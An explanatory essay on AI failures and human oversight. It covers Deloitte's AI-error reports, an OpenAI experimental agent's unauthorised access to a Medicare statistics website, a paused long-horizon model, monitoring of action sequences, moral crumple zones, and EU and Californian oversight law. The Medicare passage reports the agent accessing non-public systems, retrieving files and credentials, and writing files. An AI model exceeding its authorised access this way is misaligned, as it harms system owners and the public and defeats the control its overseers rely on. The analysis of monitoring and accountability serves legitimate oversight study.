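Deloitte answered for the errors as a firm. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the total. In a letter of apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It added that it was taking action under its internal policies. That action may or may not have included disciplining individuals.

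Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had explained the nature and cause of the errors to its client. The client replied that nobody had told it that AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to correct the statement.

Deloitte then corrected the citations, rewrote the summary of the court case and disclosed that it had used AI. In its covering letter, however, it said that the disclosure was about the approved analysis of code, and it did not mention the citations. The firm said that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The corrected version also needed correction, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) carries a note that another version replaced it in February 2026.

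Deloitte may not have solved the problem elsewhere. According to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*, Western Australia suspended the firm from most state government work for three months after finding AI-generated errors in a report on merging universities. The state also demanded a refund of the A$166,000 fee.

### OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to use published statistics to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, the model had difficulty finding the figures and gained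 access to non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

The model could therefore act on the internet, but OpenAI had not authorised it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

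| Date in 2026 | Days since access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gains access to the website |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm that the website had a weakness |
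| 6 October | 109 | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI had enough data to reconstruct the agent's actions, but nobody was looking for this kind of behaviour when it happened. The company found the incident only because it began checking old records after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. That check covered billions of training and evaluation runs. At one second per run, a person would need almost 32 years to review a billion of them, so supervisors depended on software to pick out the runs that mattered.

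The delay after the discovery had a different cause. OpenAI knew about the access for at least 29 days before it told the Australian government, and then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days later. OpenAI's first account, the September email, reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

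OpenAI answered for the failure as a company, publishing a written apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. Eight days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person at the hearing in Sydney, after chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes Kwon saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information." The legal consequences were slight. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

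OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and now gives models stored copies of web pages. It also paused training and evaluation that let its most capable models use tools. It says its current monitoring would have detected the agent's behaviour and urgently alerted staff. But the company was assessing its own monitoring against a case it already knew, so its claim does not show how well the monitoring would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

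### A model that OpenAI paused

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a long-horizon model, one built to work on a task for a long time. The company later restored access and began monitoring the model's actions in sequence.

Sequences of actions need checking because each step may be acceptable when the whole is not. Suppose an invoice agent adds a supplier on Monday, changes the supplier's bank details on Wednesday and schedules a payment on Friday. A manager who approves each step separately may see nothing odd, but bank details that change within two days of a supplier being added are a common reason to suspect fraud. A monitor would have to connect the three actions to flag the problem.

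OpenAI took responsibility for this model by withdrawing it, a form of oversight that does not require anyone to correct the model's work. A company can also withdraw an agent it no longer trusts if staff can still do the job without it. OpenAI's decision to restore access shows that it was satisfied with the new monitoring, but not how many harmful sequences the monitoring would miss.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

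Somebody noticed each of these failures, and the public heard about them. Rudge happened to know the work of an academic cited in Deloitte's report. If the false references had been in a field that no reader knew well, the report might still be online in its original form. OpenAI looked for earlier incidents because it had just had a more serious one.

Errors in reports for governments are also more likely to become public, because departments have to release documents on request and ministers have to answer questions in parliament, while a private client that finds invented references can settle quietly. We can't infer much about one firm's error rate from two flawed reports unless we know how many reports it wrote with AI and how many of those anyone checked. OpenAI knows roughly how many runs it reviewed, but it can count only the incidents that its review detected.

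A client could estimate the share of consultants' reports that contain invented references by choosing 200 reports at random and checking ten references in each. If the check found invented references in 6 reports, the estimate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. The true rate would probably be higher, because reports with a single invented reference would often pass the check.

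### The moral crumple zone

Organisations took the public blame in the Australian cases, but in other failures it has fallen on the person closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

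One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the control room had given them misleading information.

An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car steered and braked by itself, and a safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The driver was looking at a phone just before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this inattention was the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks badly and doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. The car's software detected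 Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it returned to two when it resumed testing. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver was partly at fault, but Elish's idea applies whenever a person's share of the blame is larger than their share of control. Uber had chosen the software, the staffing and the driver's job of watching a car that usually drove itself. Bainbridge said people cannot do this kind of work well for long.

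A company can look for the same mismatch before anything goes wrong. Suppose a finance manager has two minutes to approve each of Heath Ledger's packets, cannot open the original invoices and has to explain every delay to the head of department. If the agent pays a fraudster, the manager's signature will be on the approval, but other people decided how much time and information the manager had. Naming a responsible person is fair only if the company also gives that person the means to do the job. Some managers in the AI-employee experiment made the opposite mistake and shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI.

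### What the law requires

By December 2026, Australia had announced rules on AI incidents but had not passed them. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require AI companies to report breaches and would create a regulator with power to impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. The government's review made a weaker recommendation, to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which also notes that the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them.

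European and Californian laws say more about the supervision of AI at work.

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems | Design them so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, override the output and stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
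| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use those systems | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months; tell workers before using it at work | Same dates |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that use personal data to make decisions about people | Avoid significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless an exception applies | In application since May 2018 |
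| Platform Work Directive | EU countries, which must impose the duties on platforms such as delivery apps | Require a person to decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 |
| California's law of September 2026 | Employers | Not leave a dismissal to AI alone | Enacted |

#### The EU AI Act

The Act's high-risk category includes AI that employers use to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to evaluate their performance, or to assign tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. It would probably cover software that scores the clerks who supervise an invoice-matching agent, though not normally the agent itself.

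Both articles were due to apply to these workplace systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. An employer in the EU that uses AI to rank its staff therefore does not yet have to appoint trained overseers under Article 26. Once the duties apply, breaking them can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties fall on the provider and the organisation that uses the system, not on the employee who oversees it.

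#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or a job. A company may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision.

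The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a person to the process. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that most AI systems probably fall outside the article because someone is nominally involved. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token signature is not enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated means, because its staff had little more than a symbolic role. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

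Wilson and colleagues overstate the gap when they suggest that the GDPR does not protect people once a human is involved in a decision. For example, people have a general right to see their own personal data whether or not a human took part.

#### The Platform Work Directive

The directive goes further than Article 22 because it does not allow a platform to automate an account closure even if the worker consents. Platforms must also explain decisions that an automated system made or supported, and answer a worker's request for a review within two weeks. They must have enough staff to oversee their systems effectively, and must give those staff the authority to override automated decisions. Staff who use this authority are protected from dismissal or discipline, which addresses part of Elish's concern. The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure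 on workers or endanger their health.

A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot rely directly on the directive in a case against a private platform.

#### California's law on dismissals

California's law applies to employers in general, whereas the directive covers only platform work. The California law's effect will depend on what counts as a decision by AI alone. Suppose software recommends dismissing 30 warehouse workers and a manager approves the whole list in a minute. If that counts as a human decision, the law changes very little. If the manager has to examine each worker's record and be free to reject the recommendation, the employer has to pay for several hours of the manager's time.

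None of these rules would clearly have prevented the Australian failures. Using AI to produce a report's citations is not a high-risk use, and neither case involved a decision about an individual worker. The department reclaimed the last instalment of the fee under its contract, which made that payment conditional on a report of professional quality.

### Whether a named person can oversee AI

The EU laws rest partly on the assumption that a trained person with enough authority can oversee an AI system effectively. Wilson and colleagues think policymakers have accepted this too readily. They cite Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which argues that such policies have little evidence behind them and can make matters worse. An agency might reject a flawed system that would run unsupervised, but adopt it if a person signs off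 on its decisions. When the system causes harm, the agency can blame that person.

Wilson and colleagues also object to the phrase "human in the loop". In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to the motors, so a person in the loop can change what the robot does. Someone whose colleague keeps them in the loop only receives information. A company that advertises a human in the loop may mean either. Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such phrases "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and recommend asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

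Their paper reports no experiment and relies largely on the 2024 meta-analysis described earlier for evidence that oversight fails. On average, the meta-analysis found losses only where the AI was better than the people, so it does not show that oversight always fails. But it suggests that a legal duty to appoint an overseer will not make decisions more accurate if the overseer is a worse judge than the AI.

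Overseers with training and authority may still lack time. The Platform Work Directive explicitly requires platforms to have enough staff, whereas Article 26 of the AI Act uses the vaguer phrase "necessary support". Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware that people tend to rely on machines too much, but awareness may not be enough to overcome that tendency.

Green would instead put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. An employer could test its oversight by giving reviewers past cases with known answers, including some that the algorithm got wrong, and measuring how many errors they correct and how many correct decisions they overturn.

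Defenders of mandatory oversight can reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including protecting people's dignity and making someone accountable. A person who is about to lose their job may want a human to hear their side even if the software is usually right. They may also need a reason they can dispute and someone with the power to reverse the decision.

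Contestability can also improve accuracy, because people who appeal have information the system lacks. If a platform suspends a courier's account for faking deliveries, the courier may be able to show that their phone was broken that day. Appeals also direct the reviewer to cases that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose software suspends 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly, and 40 of the wrongly suspended workers appeal, along with 60 of the others. Then 40% of the appealed suspensions are wrong, compared with 5% of all suspensions.

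| | All suspensions | Appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to review | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that are wrong | 5% | 40% |
| Break-even rate of false overrides, if the reviewer corrects 30% of errors | 1.6% | 20% |

A reviewer who wrongly reversed 10% of correct suspensions would make the results worse by reviewing every case but better by reviewing only appeals. This answers part of Green's objection, though it supports a right of appeal more than a rule that a person must approve each decision in advance.

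Appeals work only if people know about the decision and have the means to challenge it. Ten of the 50 wrongly suspended workers in the example never appeal. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked them, let alone that it misread their qualifications.

The accountability argument also has limits. Naming a responsible person gives workers someone to complain to, but that person may become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over, if the company has not given them time, information and the power to say no. Accountability is more useful when it also extends to the managers who bought the system and decided how many people would supervise it. This makes the AI Act's legal duties on organisations easier to defend than its reliance on individual overseers.

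Some errors give nobody a reason to appeal. If an agent pays an invoice twice, the supplier may not report it, and a fraudster who gets paid certainly won't. The company would need to check approved invoices at random to find those payments.
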